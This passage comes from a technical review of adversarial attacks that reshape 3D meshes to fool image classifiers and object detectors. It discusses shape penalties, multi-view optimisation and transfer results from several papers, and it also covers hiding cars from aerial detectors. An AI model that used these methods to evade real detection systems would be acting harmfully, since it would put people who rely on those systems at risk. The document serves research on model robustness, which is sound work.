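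An attacker can also restrict the direction of movement. If vertices may move only along the surface normal n, the new position is

v′ = v + a n

and the attack has to choose just one number, a, for each vertex instead of three coordinates. Vertices can no longer slide sideways across a flat area, which is one way for triangles to fold over.

Liu and colleagues don't impose this rule, but their gradient has nearly the same effect, because the shading of each face moves its corners only along that face's normal. In a flat area, every face around a vertex has the same normal, so the vertex moves straight in or out. On a ridge, the vertex's movement combines the normal directions of the two sides.

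Restricting vertices to move along their normals does not prevent spikes, because a spike is a large movement in that direction. It also allows intersections. The two sides of a thin panel can pass through each other, and vertices moving outwards in an inside corner can collide because their normals converge.

Some attacks on point clouds do the opposite. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) describes 3D-PGD, which keeps only the part of each movement tangent to the surface, to reduce the number of stray points. This can work because a point-cloud network receives the coordinates directly. An image classifier's input would not change if vertices slid within a flat, evenly coloured panel, so the same rule would remove most of the attacker's control over shading.

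### Keeping the curvature

Miao and colleagues designed a penalty that tolerates the sharp features of the original but not new ones. It uses the Gaussian curvature, which they calculate at each vertex as

K(v) = (2π − Σθ) / A

where the θ are the angles of the triangles that meet at the vertex and A is the area of a small patch around it. On a flat surface the angles add up to a full turn, 2π, and the curvature is zero. At the corner of a cube there are only three right angles, so a quarter of a turn is missing. Raising a vertex in the flat sheet by the length of one edge reduces its six angles from 60 degrees to about 41, leaving a gap of about 112 degrees.

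The penalty is the average of (K(v′) − K(v))² over all the vertices. It is zero for an unchanged cube and large for a cube with a new spike on one of its faces.

Miao and colleagues support this with a theorem. They argue that if the curvature changes by less than a small amount ε everywhere, the lengths of curves drawn on the surface also change only slightly, which they call being ε-isometric. The theorem can't hold as broadly as they state it, because stretching a flat sheet to twice its width leaves the curvature at zero but doubles the length of every line across it. Folding a sheet along a straight line also leaves its Gaussian curvature at zero, so an attack on images could put long pleats across a flat panel, which would add little to the penalty but could change the shading a great deal.

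The method combines three penalties, weighting curvature at 1, edge length at 0.8 and shape smoothness at 0.2. The last two may catch some of the changes that the curvature penalty misses. In targeted attacks on the point-cloud classifier PointNet, the method succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Mesh Attack, and its curvature error was a twelfth as large. The method minimizes this error, so the comparison favours it, but its shapes also look smoother in the paper's pictures.

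The result may not carry over to image classifiers. PointNet received 1,024 points sampled from each mesh, and lighting did not affect them. Fine roughness barely moves those points, so an attack loses little effectiveness by avoiding it. In a rendered image, the same roughness can brighten or darken many mesh faces, and an attack that had to preserve the curvature would probably lose more effectiveness.

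### Choosing the weights

A penalty's weight matters as much as its formula. Miao and colleagues varied the weights of the two supporting penalties one at a time and measured the success rate of targeted attacks on PointNet.

| Weight, relative to the default | Success when varying shape smoothness | Success when varying edge length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
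| 5 | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 63.0% |

Penalty weights up to the defaults give the attacker a tidier surface with almost no loss in attack success. Higher weights start to block the attack. These results again come from point clouds, so how much this happens on images is an open question.

Xiao and colleagues ran five rounds of 1,000 passes for each attack as a binary search for the weight λ. The usual version of this search raises the weight after a successful round and lowers it after a failure, halving the remaining range each time. Miao and colleagues set the overall weight of their penalties in a similar way, over ten rounds starting from 1,500.

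A search like this makes a high success rate easier to reach because the program can relax the penalty whenever an object proves difficult. Difficult objects then end up with larger distortions instead of counting as failed attacks, so a success rate of nearly 100 percent is informative only alongside the size of the changes. The two rooftop attacks avoid this problem by fixing the weight of the shape smoothness penalty at 0.001.

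TT3D, an attack by Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, changes an object's colours as well as its vertices. It combines four penalties:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Squared difference between images of the original and altered object | 1 |
| Chamfer distance | 3,000 |
| Shape smoothness | 0.001 |
| Edge length | 0.01 |

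The Chamfer distance doesn't necessarily dominate the sum despite its large weight, because the four quantities have different units and typical sizes. Another weight, β, multiplies the whole sum. Huang and colleagues tried three values of β and compared the resulting images using standard measures of image quality. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images, a higher signal-to-noise ratio means smaller pixel errors, and a lower perceptual distance means that a neural network computes more similar features for the images.

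| Overall weight β | Structural similarity | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.874 | 22.5 | 0.145 |
| 10³ | 0.904 | 28.0 | 0.115 |
| 10⁴ | 0.949 | 33.3 | 0.087 |
| No attack | 0.982 | 39.0 | 0.029 |

The last row isn't perfect because TT3D first reconstructs each object from photographs. Raising β from 10² to 10⁴ cut the squared pixel error to about a twelfth, but success rates fell, and Huang and colleagues settled on 10³. β scales all four penalties together, so the test can't show which of them protects the shape. The image measures also mix changes in colour with changes in geometry. Huang and colleagues report that changing only the geometry, while keeping it natural, hardly ever produced the chosen label.

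### A penalty or a built-in limit

Ideally, the attack would use a test that accepts any shape someone could build and rejects all others. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem this way but notes that such a test is hard to implement. The paper describes two substitutes. The attacker can add a penalty to the loss or rewrite the variables so that the optimizer cannot produce a forbidden shape.

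The LiDAR study by Tu and colleagues takes the second route for its bounding box. Leaving out rotation and movement of the whole object, each coordinate of a vertex is

v = s · b · sigmoid(u)

where b is the limit, s is +1 or −1 depending on the side of the centre where the vertex started, and u is the number that the optimizer adjusts. Since the sigmoid never reaches 1, a vertex with a limit of 0.7 metres can't go past it, whatever the value of u. At u = 0 it is 0.35 metres from the centre, and at u = 3 about 0.67 metres. The fixed sign keeps the vertex on its own side, which also makes it harder for the object to turn inside out.

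Tu and colleagues chose this method because pulling vertices back into the box after each step conflicts with momentum. Adam's running average of past gradients keeps pushing a vertex outwards after the program has returned it to the boundary. The conflict can't be very serious, since the later rooftop attack used Adam and also pulled vertices back. Cheng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, which has no momentum, worked as well as Adam or better against LiDAR detectors.

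The sigmoid also has a drawback, because it is almost flat near the limit. The same change in u moves a vertex less than a fifth as far at u = 3 as at u = 0, so a vertex that drifts to the edge of the box may get stuck there.

A built-in limit always holds, but it is practical only for simple quantities such as position or size. A penalty can cover something as complicated as curvature, but the attacker can always accept a large penalty if the gain in the recognition loss is large enough. Squared penalties also restrict small displacements very little, because a displacement one tenth as large receives one hundredth of the penalty. Many attacks therefore use both. Cheng and colleagues, for example, combine a box limit with a shape smoothness penalty.

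They think box limits and surface smoothness "do not adequately capture physical feasibility", and that the field needs better constraints that an optimizer can still differentiate. Among the finished objects in white-box tests, they found no clear link between the success rate and the mesh's size, smoothness or amount of change. But in other comparisons, attacks that started from a larger sphere generally worked better, and objects that covered more area when seen from above did more to lower the bird's-eye accuracy of detectors they weren't optimized against.

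### Closed surfaces, thickness and visibility

A 3D printer needs a surface that separates inside from outside. Moving vertices can't tear a closed mesh open, because its triangles keep the same corners. But many 3D models already have gaps, and none of these penalties fills them. Miao and colleagues converted their models to closed surfaces before altering them. Even a closed mesh can be unusable if it passes through itself. The penalties make this less likely but don't rule it out.

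None of the penalties measures thickness either. The upper and lower surfaces of a wing connect only around its rim, so a vertex on one side isn't a neighbour of the vertex directly beneath it. If the wing is 1 mm thick and each surface moves inwards by 0.4 mm, only 0.2 mm of material is left. Both surfaces can stay smooth, and a displacement cap of 0.4 mm would allow the change. An attacker who wants to print the object has to check the thickness separately.

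Geometric penalties do not measure whether people would notice the change. A half-millimetre dent may be invisible on foam and obvious on polished metal, but every geometric penalty gives it the same value on both. Image measures such as those used for TT3D come closer to what people see, but only for the viewpoints and lighting tested. Xiao and colleagues asked human viewers which of two categories an object belonged to, but did not ask whether its shape looked wrong.

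## Rendered tests from a fixed camera

The easiest test of an adversarial mesh is to give the network the same image that the attacker optimized, with the same camera, light and renderer. Success shows that the attacker can find a shape that works in that image, but not that the shape still works after the camera moves. Two experiments from 2018 provide most of the numbers for such tests. Both left the object's colours unchanged, so they are the clearest evidence on the effect of shape.

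### Seven classes and six wrong labels

Xiao and colleagues took their objects from PASCAL3D+, a dataset that matches photographs with CAD models. They used seven classes: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables and sofas. Each model had a uniform colour, and they scaled it to fit between −1 and 1, so it was about two units long.

For each picture, they placed the camera at random, at any angle around the object and any elevation from level with it to directly overhead. One distant lamp and uniform ambient light lit the scene. The lamp's direction was always within 60 degrees of the camera's, so it shone roughly from the camera's side of the object. This probably helped the attack, which gets no shading gradient from unlit faces.

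Xiao and colleagues then ran the unaltered renders through DenseNet and Inception-v3 and discarded every render that either network misclassified. They kept 72 settings per class, or 504 renders in all. For each render they ran a separate attack towards each of the other six classes, which makes 3,024 targeted attacks on shape per network.

| Network | Target class | Success | Reported distance |
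|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Easiest | 100% | 0.000084 |
| DenseNet | Average of all six | 100% | 0.00018 |
| DenseNet | Hardest | 100% | 0.00030 |
| Inception-v3 | Easiest | 100% | 0.000048 |
| Inception-v3 | Average of all six | 99.8% | 0.00012 |
| Inception-v3 | Hardest | 98.6% | 0.00023 |

The Inception-v3 figures would fit just seven failures in 3,024 attacks, all on the hardest targets, since seven out of 504 is 1.4 percent.

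Some of these attacks were between similar classes, such as chairs, sofas and dining tables. But others had to turn a bottle into an aeroplane, for example, and attacks on even the hardest target classes nearly always worked. The task may be a little easier than it sounds if several ImageNet categories counted as a hit for one class. ImageNet has no single category for boats, for instance, only speedboats, canoes, lifeboats and so on. Xiao and colleagues matched their seven classes to ImageNet categories but don't say how many categories counted.

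They also ran attacks that changed the colours of the mesh faces and left the shape alone. The two classifiers' success rates were almost swapped compared with the shape attacks. Inception-v3 gave the target label every time, and DenseNet did so in 99.8 percent of attacks overall and 98.6 percent for the hardest targets. The average colour change was 0.011 for DenseNet and 0.013 for Inception-v3, or about three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

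Shape and colour can produce much the same shading under one camera and one light, so it isn't surprising that they did equally well. The experiment shows that an attack doesn't need paint, but with only one camera and one light it can't show whether shape is a better or worse thing to attack. The search for the penalty weight also helped to keep the rates high.

### A distance that isn't a length

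The last column of the table gives the displacement smoothness penalty, not the distance the surface moved. Converting the penalty into millimetres requires knowing the mesh and the pattern of movement.

The possible readings of the reported 0.00018 imply very different changes to the shape. Suppose an aeroplane is 30 metres long and its mesh has 10,000 vertices, and therefore about 30,000 edges. One unit in the model is then 15 metres. If 0.00018 is the plain sum in the printed formula, the displacements of neighbouring vertices typically differ by about 0.8 mm. If the code divided that sum by the number of vertices, they typically differ by about 8 cm.

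Even the right choice between these two wouldn't show how far any vertex moved, because small differences can add up across a surface. For example, a slope that rises 0.8 mm per edge is 4 cm high after fifty edges.

The figures are more useful for comparing attacks. The penalty for the hardest targets was about four to five times that for the easiest. Because the penalty grows with the square of the displacement, the hardest targets needed changes roughly twice as large if the pattern of movement was similar. By the same reasoning, the average attack on Inception-v3 needed changes about a fifth smaller than the average attack on DenseNet. This difference is more informative than the networks' failure rates, since both failed almost every time.

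### Where the vertices moved

To see where the attack had changed each object, Xiao and colleagues coloured the meshes by how far each vertex had moved. They drew each mesh from the camera used in the attack and from a standard angle, looking down at 45 degrees. From these heatmaps, they concluded that sharply curved regions near the camera moved most, which they attributed to the effect on the normals.

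The shading gradient may explain why an attack gains more from moving vertices at sharp edges than in flat areas. Raising one vertex in a flat area tilts the faces on one side of it towards the lamp and those on the other side away. The total brightness hardly changes, so the attack gains something only if the network reacts differently to the pixels on the two sides. At a sharp edge, the two sides already face different ways, and their changes in brightness don't cancel. Nearness to the camera also matters because a nearby triangle covers more pixels than a distant one of the same size.

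The heatmaps can't separate these effects from the effect of Neural Mesh Renderer's substitute gradient. Xiao and colleagues also compare displacement with curvature only visually, using side-by-side maps of one object, and give no measure of correlation.

They call the regions with large movements vulnerable and suggest that the maps could help make models trained on 3D meshes more robust. This goes a little further than the evidence, because a heatmap only shows where the optimizer moved vertices under one penalty. The attack might have succeeded just as easily by moving other vertices. A direct test would be to hold the sharp edges still and run the attack again. If success stayed near 100 percent, protecting the edges would be of little use.

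### What people could still recognise

To compare people with the networks, Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They showed participants pictures that had fooled the networks. Each picture appeared in the middle of the screen for two seconds, and the participant then had unlimited time to choose between the true class and the attacker's target, shown in random order. Five people saw each picture.

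The researchers collected 3,820 answers from 49 people, which implies 764 pictures. Of these answers, 99.29 percent were correct, with a reported spread of 1.96 points. About 27 answers were therefore wrong, compared with about 1,910 expected from guessing.

Xiao and colleagues limited each person to 50 trials, so 49 people could have given at most 2,450 answers, fewer than the number reported. Perhaps the limit applied to each batch of pictures. The discrepancy doesn't cast much doubt on the main finding, because the error rate is so low that a few unusually active participants couldn't have hidden a real problem.

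The study supports only the conclusion that people still saw an aeroplane as an aeroplane, and not as a bicycle, after looking for two seconds. This matters because if the attack had really turned the aeroplane into a bicycle, the network would have been right to call it one. Xiao and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the changes are "negligible to human perception", but it can't support that claim. A participant who noticed a badly dented fuselage would still have chosen aeroplane over bicycle, and had no way to report the dents.

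Xiao and colleagues could have measured whether people notice the change by showing each altered object beside the original and asking which one looked wrong. They could also have shown the altered object from the side, where bumps that face the camera stick out. They report a single percentage for pictures with altered shapes and pictures with altered colours together, so the result for shape alone is unclear. The best evidence that the changes are barely noticeable is the set of example pictures, which they picked at random.

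### Optimized and random displacements

A network might fail on a reshaped object simply because the surface has become rough. Moving the vertices at random by similar amounts controls for this. *Adversarial Geometry and Lighting using a Differentiable Renderer* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018), the first version of *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, reports this comparison.

The researchers bought or downloaded 75 detailed 3D models from two online marketplaces. Unlike the objects in *MeshAdv*, these had realistic colours and patterns. They scaled the models to the range from −1 to 1 and rendered them from 16 directions, at two zoom settings and against various backgrounds. They kept 10,000 pictures that the classifier ResNet-101 labelled correctly.

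When Liu and colleagues set no limit on the displacement, the attack always fooled the network. They then capped the displacement at 0.002 units per axis, which is 1 mm on an object one metre long.

| What changed | Optimized | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex positions, up to 0.002 per axis | 95.3% | 17.5% |
| Lighting, up to 0.1 per coefficient | 61.0% | 9.1% |

Random displacements caused an error in about one picture in six, so roughness alone does some damage. Optimizing the displacements raised the error rate by another 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the direction of each small displacement matters. The objects kept their original patterns, so the attack doesn't depend on plain objects.

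A stricter control might narrow the gap, though it seems unlikely to close one this large. Liu and colleagues don't say how they drew the random displacements. If they drew them uniformly from the permitted range, the average movement along each axis was only half the limit, whereas an optimized attack can move many vertices all the way to it. The optimized attack also had several steps to find an error. A fairer comparison would match the average movement, give the random method as many tries, and include smooth random bumps as well as separate movements of each vertex.

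The 10,000 pictures also show at most 2,400 different views, from 75 models, 16 directions and two zoom settings. The rest repeat these views against different backgrounds, which Liu and colleagues found had little influence on the predictions. The results are therefore more precise for these 75 objects than for objects in general.

The 95.3 percent also cannot be compared with the 99.8 percent from *MeshAdv*. The first is presumably an untargeted rate, which is easier to achieve, but *MeshAdv* had no cap on displacement. Xiao and colleagues criticise the other group's attacks for using targets that are too close to one another, such as jaguar and elephant. They also argue that a custom-made renderer makes it hard to tell whether the object or the renderer causes the error. Their own main test has a milder form of this problem, because its images come from the same renderer that supplied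 the gradients. They also tried the meshes in the photorealistic renderer Mitsuba, where targeted attacks rarely transferred directly.

### Hiding a table, a dog and a bicycle

For object detection, Xiao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, which its developers had trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They built a synthetic room with a desk and a chair and placed the Stanford Bunny, a standard test model in computer graphics, on the desk. By changing only the bunny's shape, they made the detector miss the desk in one version and detect nothing in another. Changing only the bunny's colours produced the same two results.

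The bunny can hide the table underneath it because this type of detector combines information from wide areas of the image. The pixels on the bunny therefore affect the scores of the boxes that would mark the table, and the attack changes the bunny's shading to lower those scores. The room had one directional lamp and little ambient light, which are good conditions for an attack through shading.

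The outdoor version used a real photograph of a dog and a bicycle. Xiao and colleagues used a sky model to estimate the daylight in the photograph, lit their mesh to match, and rendered it into the picture. One altered mesh made YOLOv3 miss the dog, and another made it miss the bicycle. In the control images with the unaltered mesh, YOLOv3 detected both.

Changing shape alone succeeded in four scenes, two indoors and two outdoors. These are only demonstrations, because Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of attempts and so give no success rate. The pictures also don't show how close the hidden objects' scores were to the detector's threshold. If the dog's score fell from 0.95 to just below the threshold, a slightly different exposure might bring its box back. The dog and the bicycle were real, but the altered mesh existed only digitally and was added after the photographs were taken.

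### Selected pictures

Both groups tested only pictures that the networks had classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a picture that was already misclassified would count as a success in an untargeted attack. The success rates therefore apply only to these selected views, and neither group reports how many others it rejected.

The number could be large. Hull and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues in which Inception-v3 recognised objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97 percent of possible poses. Many of those poses were probably stranger than anything in *MeshAdv*, which never rendered an object from below. Still, plain grey-looking CAD models are unlike the photographs in ImageNet, and a network may have misclassified many of them before any attack.

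The selection could bias the results in either direction. Some pictures may have passed only narrowly, so a tiny change of shape would be enough to make the network misclassify them. Requiring two networks to agree, as Xiao and colleagues did, favours clear views that should be harder to attack. Breaking down the results by the network's initial confidence would help to show the direction of the bias. Liu and colleagues plotted ResNet-101's confidence to show that their renders were realistic enough, but they didn't compare it with the success of the attack.

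Another weakness is that Xiao and colleagues give the number of camera and lighting settings for each class, but not the number of different CAD models. Seventy-two views of one aeroplane would support a much weaker conclusion about aeroplanes than one view each of 72 different models.

### Newer networks

The classifiers in these tests date from 2015 and 2016, and YOLOv3 from 2018. All of them are convolutional networks, which first analyze an image in small overlapping patches. Many current systems use vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other from the first layer, or vision-language models, which answer questions about images. There seems to be no published test of a shape-only mesh attack on either. In their 2024 survey, Hull and colleagues still listed the transformers ViT and DeiT among the targets for future research.

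Recent work comes close to filling this gap but does not. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (2024) uses 3D objects to attack CLIP ViT-B/16, an image-and-text model with a vision transformer. However, it adds noise to the photographs from which a program reconstructs each object, so it is closer to an attack on colour than on shape. *Tex3D* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images and everyday-language instructions. It optimizes the texture of an object in the robot's surroundings and deliberately leaves the geometry unchanged.

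Two other studies do change shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) bends the meshes of objects that a simulated robot handles. The method pulls on a few chosen points, spreads the movement smoothly over the surface, and searches without gradients for small deformations that make the robot fail. These failures aren't evidence of errors in vision, because a robot can recognise an object and still fail when its gripper slips on the new shape.

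*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) is closer to the question. It represents a 2D outline as a Fourier series and optimizes the series through a differentiable drawing step to produce adversarial silhouettes for image networks. The early mesh attacks worked largely through shading, though, which a silhouette lacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers object classification and captioning by language models that take in 3D data directly, so it again involves no rendered images.

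The older results may not carry over unchanged to newer networks. Hull and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment, ViewFool, in which ViT-B/16 resisted adversarial viewpoints better than the convolutional network ResNet-50. That attack moved the camera and not the vertices, so it only hints at how newer networks would handle changes to the mesh. An attacker with full access to a newer network, a fixed camera and no cap on displacement would probably still succeed most of the time, because they could compute its gradients just as easily. How far the vertices would have to move is much harder to guess. Using a cap in real units, like the 0.002 that Liu and colleagues used, would make the answer comparable with the 2018 results.

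## Rendered tests from new viewpoints

A mesh that fools a network from one camera position may not fool it from another, because moving the camera changes the picture. If the lamp doesn't move, a matte face looks equally bright from every direction, but its share of the picture changes as the camera moves. A face whose normal points 60 degrees away from the camera shows half the area it would show head-on. If the camera moves 30 degrees towards the normal, the face covers about 73 percent more of the picture. If the camera moves 30 degrees the other way, the face is edge-on and disappears.

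From a new viewpoint, the light and dark patches that fooled the network stretch, shrink and shift relative to one another. The outline also changes, and faces that were hidden during the attack come into view. Those faces had little or no gradient, so they still look much as they did on the original object. The brightness of each face also changes if the lamp moves with the camera or the object turns under a fixed lamp.

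### Optimizing for several views

The usual remedy is to optimize one mesh for several cameras at once. The program renders the mesh from each camera, calculates a loss for each picture and adds up the gradients:

V ← V − γ Σᵢ ∂L/∂Iᵢ · ∂Iᵢ/∂V

Here Iᵢ is the image from camera i. Liu and colleagues give this update for lighting, and they also optimize shapes over several views. If one camera's gradient would move a vertex outwards by 1 mm and another's would move it inwards by 0.8 mm, the vertex moves outwards by only 0.2 mm, and the attack gains little in either view.

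Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe this problem in attacks that repaint vehicles. Gradients from similar views largely repeat each other, while those from very different views can cancel out. Their method starts with the view where the loss is highest and removes from each later gradient any part that lies along the earlier ones. For two views, the second gradient becomes

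g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

The correction favours the first view. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), a small step along the plain sum improves both views equally. A step along the corrected sum improves the first view five times as much as the plain sum does, but makes the second worse. This may be worthwhile if the first view is the one limiting the attack. Liang and colleagues report an average gain of about 11 percent in success across viewing angles, using this method together with a correction for distance. They changed only colours, but vertex gradients can conflict in the same way.

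A fixed list of cameras has another weakness, which is that the finished shape may work only from those cameras. Expectation over transformation, the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced for their painted turtle, draws new random views as the attack proceeds. For a mesh, the attacker would minimize

E[L_adv(R(S′; P, L))] + λ L_shape

where E is the average over random cameras P and lights L. The program estimates this average from a batch of pictures at each step. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 and reused up to 32 poses from one step to the next to save time. At least 8 poses were new each time, so a run of 1,000 steps would cover about 8,000.

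Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation on ten 3D models, with 20 random target labels for each. The objects produced the target label in 83.4 percent of new random poses, drawn from all possible rotations. Only the surface colors changed, so the test doesn't cover changes to shape, but it shows that a single object can mislead a network from most directions. They add that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, and that the method isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range.

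### Unseen views within a narrow arc

In their test of shape-only attacks, Xiao and colleagues optimized each mesh for 5, 10 or 15 fixed horizontal camera angles and then tested it from 20 other fixed angles in the same range. The table gives the share of unseen views in which the classifier produced the attacker's target label.

| Training views | 45° to 60° (15° wide) | 35° to 70° (35° wide) | 15° to 75° (60° wide) |
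|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The success rate fell in every row as the range widened and rose in every column as the attacker used more views. The density of training views across the range explains much of this pattern. With one training view every 12 degrees, the success rate was 28 percent. It rose to 38 to 45 percent with one every 6 or 7 degrees, and to 48 to 67 percent with one every 3 to 4 degrees. Beyond that, the gains were small, with rates of 73 to 79 percent for one view every 1 to 2.3 degrees.

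A wide range of viewpoints may therefore be difficult mainly because the training views are farther apart. If so, an attacker could cover a wider range by computing more views. The experiment can't show how wide the range could get, because even at 60 degrees the cameras see mostly the same side of the object.

The failures in the easiest setting are harder to explain. With fifteen training views in a range of 15 degrees, most test views would be within about a degree of a training view, yet 21 percent of the tests still failed. Either a tiny rotation was enough to undo the attack, or the mesh didn't produce the target label even in some training views. Success rates for the training views would help settle this, but Xiao and colleagues don't report them.

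They also don't say how many meshes they tested or which classifier they used. They must have tested more than one mesh, since 20 views of a single mesh can only give multiples of 5 percent, and the reported percentages include other values. The cameras varied only in horizontal angle, so the table doesn't cover higher or more distant cameras.

### Five hundred views of a shape

Liu and colleagues found that altered shapes hardly ever fooled the classifier from new viewpoints. They randomly sampled 500 views of a shape that the classifier labelled correctly, ran the attack on one or five of them and tested the altered shape on all 500. They ran the same test with altered lighting.

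| What the attacker changed | No training views | One training view | Five training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.0% | 29.4% | 64.2% |
| Shape | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

For a single shape, 0.6 percent of 500 views is three and 3.6 percent is 18. These counts may be slightly too high, because the table's caption refers to unseen views but the text describes testing on all the views. If the counts include the training views, two unseen views fooled the classifier in the first case and 13 in the second.

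The much better result for lighting makes sense, because a change of light alters faces on every side of the object, including those the training camera couldn't see. The attack could also adjust only 147 lighting coefficients, which describe smooth light from all directions, so it had little ability to fit the details of one picture. Adjusting a mesh with more than 10,000 vertices gives an attack many more ways to fit those details.

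### What could explain the gap

With five training views, Xiao and colleagues' altered shapes worked in 28 to 67 percent of unseen views, compared with 3.6 percent for Liu and colleagues' shapes. The experiments differ in many ways, and neither study varied any of them except the first two below.

| Difference | Xiao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views | 15 to 60 degrees, horizontal only | No stated limit |
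| Training views | 5, 10 or 15 | 1 or 5 |
| Goal | One chosen label | Probably any wrong label |
| Renderer's gradient | Shading and an approximate outline term | Shading only |
| Limit on the change | Smoothness penalty with a tuned weight | Not stated for this test |
| Optimizer | Adam, 1,000 passes in each of five rounds | Gradient descent, usually under ten passes |
| Surface | Uniform colour | Realistic colours |

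The range of views is the most likely explanation for the gap. The number of training views can't explain it alone, because the gap remains when both studies use five. If the 500 views were spread evenly in all directions, about 0.6 percent would lie within 9 degrees of a given training view, and about 3.6 percent would lie within 10 degrees of one of five well-separated training views. The results for shape are therefore close to those expected if the attack worked only within 9 or 10 degrees of each training view.

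In the test by Xiao and colleagues, most unseen views were probably that close to a training view even in the widest range. Their experiment mostly measured whether an attack works between the cameras it was built for, while the one by Liu and colleagues mostly measured whether it works far from them. This is conjecture, since Liu and colleagues don't report how the views were distributed or which ones fooled the network. But when Xiao and colleagues widened the range from 15 to 60 degrees, the attack's success rate fell by 31 to 39 percentage points.

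The difference in goals should have narrowed the gap, because targeted attacks are harder. But it could have widened the gap if the targeted attack raised the network's confidence in the target label enough for that label to persist after a small rotation. The long optimization may also have helped by raising this confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the network makes a mistake leaves the object barely misclassified, so a slight turn could restore the right label.

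The size of the change could matter too. Xiao and colleagues didn't cap displacements. Liu and colleagues capped them at 0.002 units in their comparison with random changes, but they don't say whether they used a cap for the 500 views. If they did, the cap may have been too tight for an attack that had to work from several directions.

The renderer is another possible explanation. An attack that follows only the shading gradient can't deliberately reshape the outline, although it is unclear whether changes to the outline survive a new viewpoint any better than changes to the shading. The realistic colours in the other study may also have helped the network, since a jaguar's spots still identify it when the camera moves away from the altered shading. Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations by changing one factor at a time. The simplest check would be to run the *MeshAdv* attack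 on views from all around the object.

### A jaguar with two wrong labels

Liu and colleagues also altered one jaguar mesh so that the classifier labelled it as a cat from one view and as a dog from another. They gave each view its own target label in the loss and optimized one set of vertices for both.

Each view is a separate constraint on the optimizer. An object that gets the target label in one view may get a different label in another, including the correct one. The attack could adjust tens of thousands of coordinates, so two constraints probably left it plenty of freedom, especially if the cameras saw different parts of the body. Covering a continuous range of viewpoints is harder. The jaguar's label could change anywhere between the two cameras, but an attack on a moving vehicle's camera would have to work along its whole path.

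The jaguar is a single example with no success rate, and both labels are animals, one of them another feline. An aeroplane classified as a bicycle from the left and a bottle from the right would be stronger evidence.

An attacker who controls colour can more easily make an object look different from different viewpoints. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft blobs whose colour can vary with the viewing direction. The experiment built a car from 210 pictures, with a road texture in 80 overhead views, a stop-sign texture in 20 views from behind and the car's normal appearance in the other 110. The detector YOLOv8 missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views, but also in 30 of the 110 normal views. Ordinary matte paint can't change colour with the viewing angle, so a shape-only attack must rely on which faces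 are visible and how they overlap.

### Cars seen from above

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer test that uses many random views. The researchers changed only the shape of cars to try to hide them from detectors that analyse aerial pictures. They optimized one displacement map for many car models, choosing a random car and background for each training picture. The map moves vertices along lines from the centre of the car and keeps the left and right sides symmetrical.

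In the rendered test scenes, cars faced random directions and the camera was up to 20 degrees from vertical. The shape-only attack had an effective success rate of 89.8 percent, averaged over three detectors. This figure is the share of originally detected cars that the detectors missed after the attack, minus a correction for cars they detected only after the attack. The attack was white-box, because the researchers had optimized it against the same three detectors.

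This high rate is compatible with the poor results of Liu and colleagues. From above, turning a car mostly rotates the picture, and the roof and bonnet stay in view. Camera positions within 20 degrees of vertical also make up only about 3 percent of all directions around an object.

The changes were also very large. Vertices could move by up to 0.4 times the car's width, or 72 cm on a car 1.8 metres wide. In the study's aerial images, at 12.5 cm per pixel, that is nearly six pixels on a car about 14 pixels wide. The attack therefore probably works more by changing the car's outline than by changing its fine shading. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues themselves call deformations of this size impractical.

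The paper also reports no test with random deformations, so the benefit of optimizing the shape is unclear. One of the random textures it tested, made of coloured squares, had a success rate of only about 3 percent, but a car swollen by tens of centimetres might confuse a detector whatever its exact shape. In the printed formula, a displacement map of zeros pushes every vertex outwards by half the limit, although the paper describes that map as the undeformed starting point.

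Other studies vary the viewpoint but change something else as well. Huang and colleagues, for example, alter colours along with shape, and studies of driving scenes and printed objects add new backgrounds or real cameras. There seems to be no published shape-only version of the simulation by Athalye and colleagues, which used fresh random views from every direction.

Such a test would have to account for views in which the network fails without any attack. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 combinations of scene, object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm for texture attacks. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even with its original texture.

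## Tests on other networks and other renderers

An adversarial mesh can be tested with a new network or renderer as well as from a new viewpoint. A different network may respond to other features of the same image, while a different renderer changes the image itself. The mesh can still cause errors after one of these changes but not the other, so they need separate tests.

### The same picture, another network

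Liu and colleagues ran four other image classifiers on 5,000 adversarial examples they had built on ResNet. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on each.

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 70.3% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 40.1% |
| Lighting | 81.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 43.5% |

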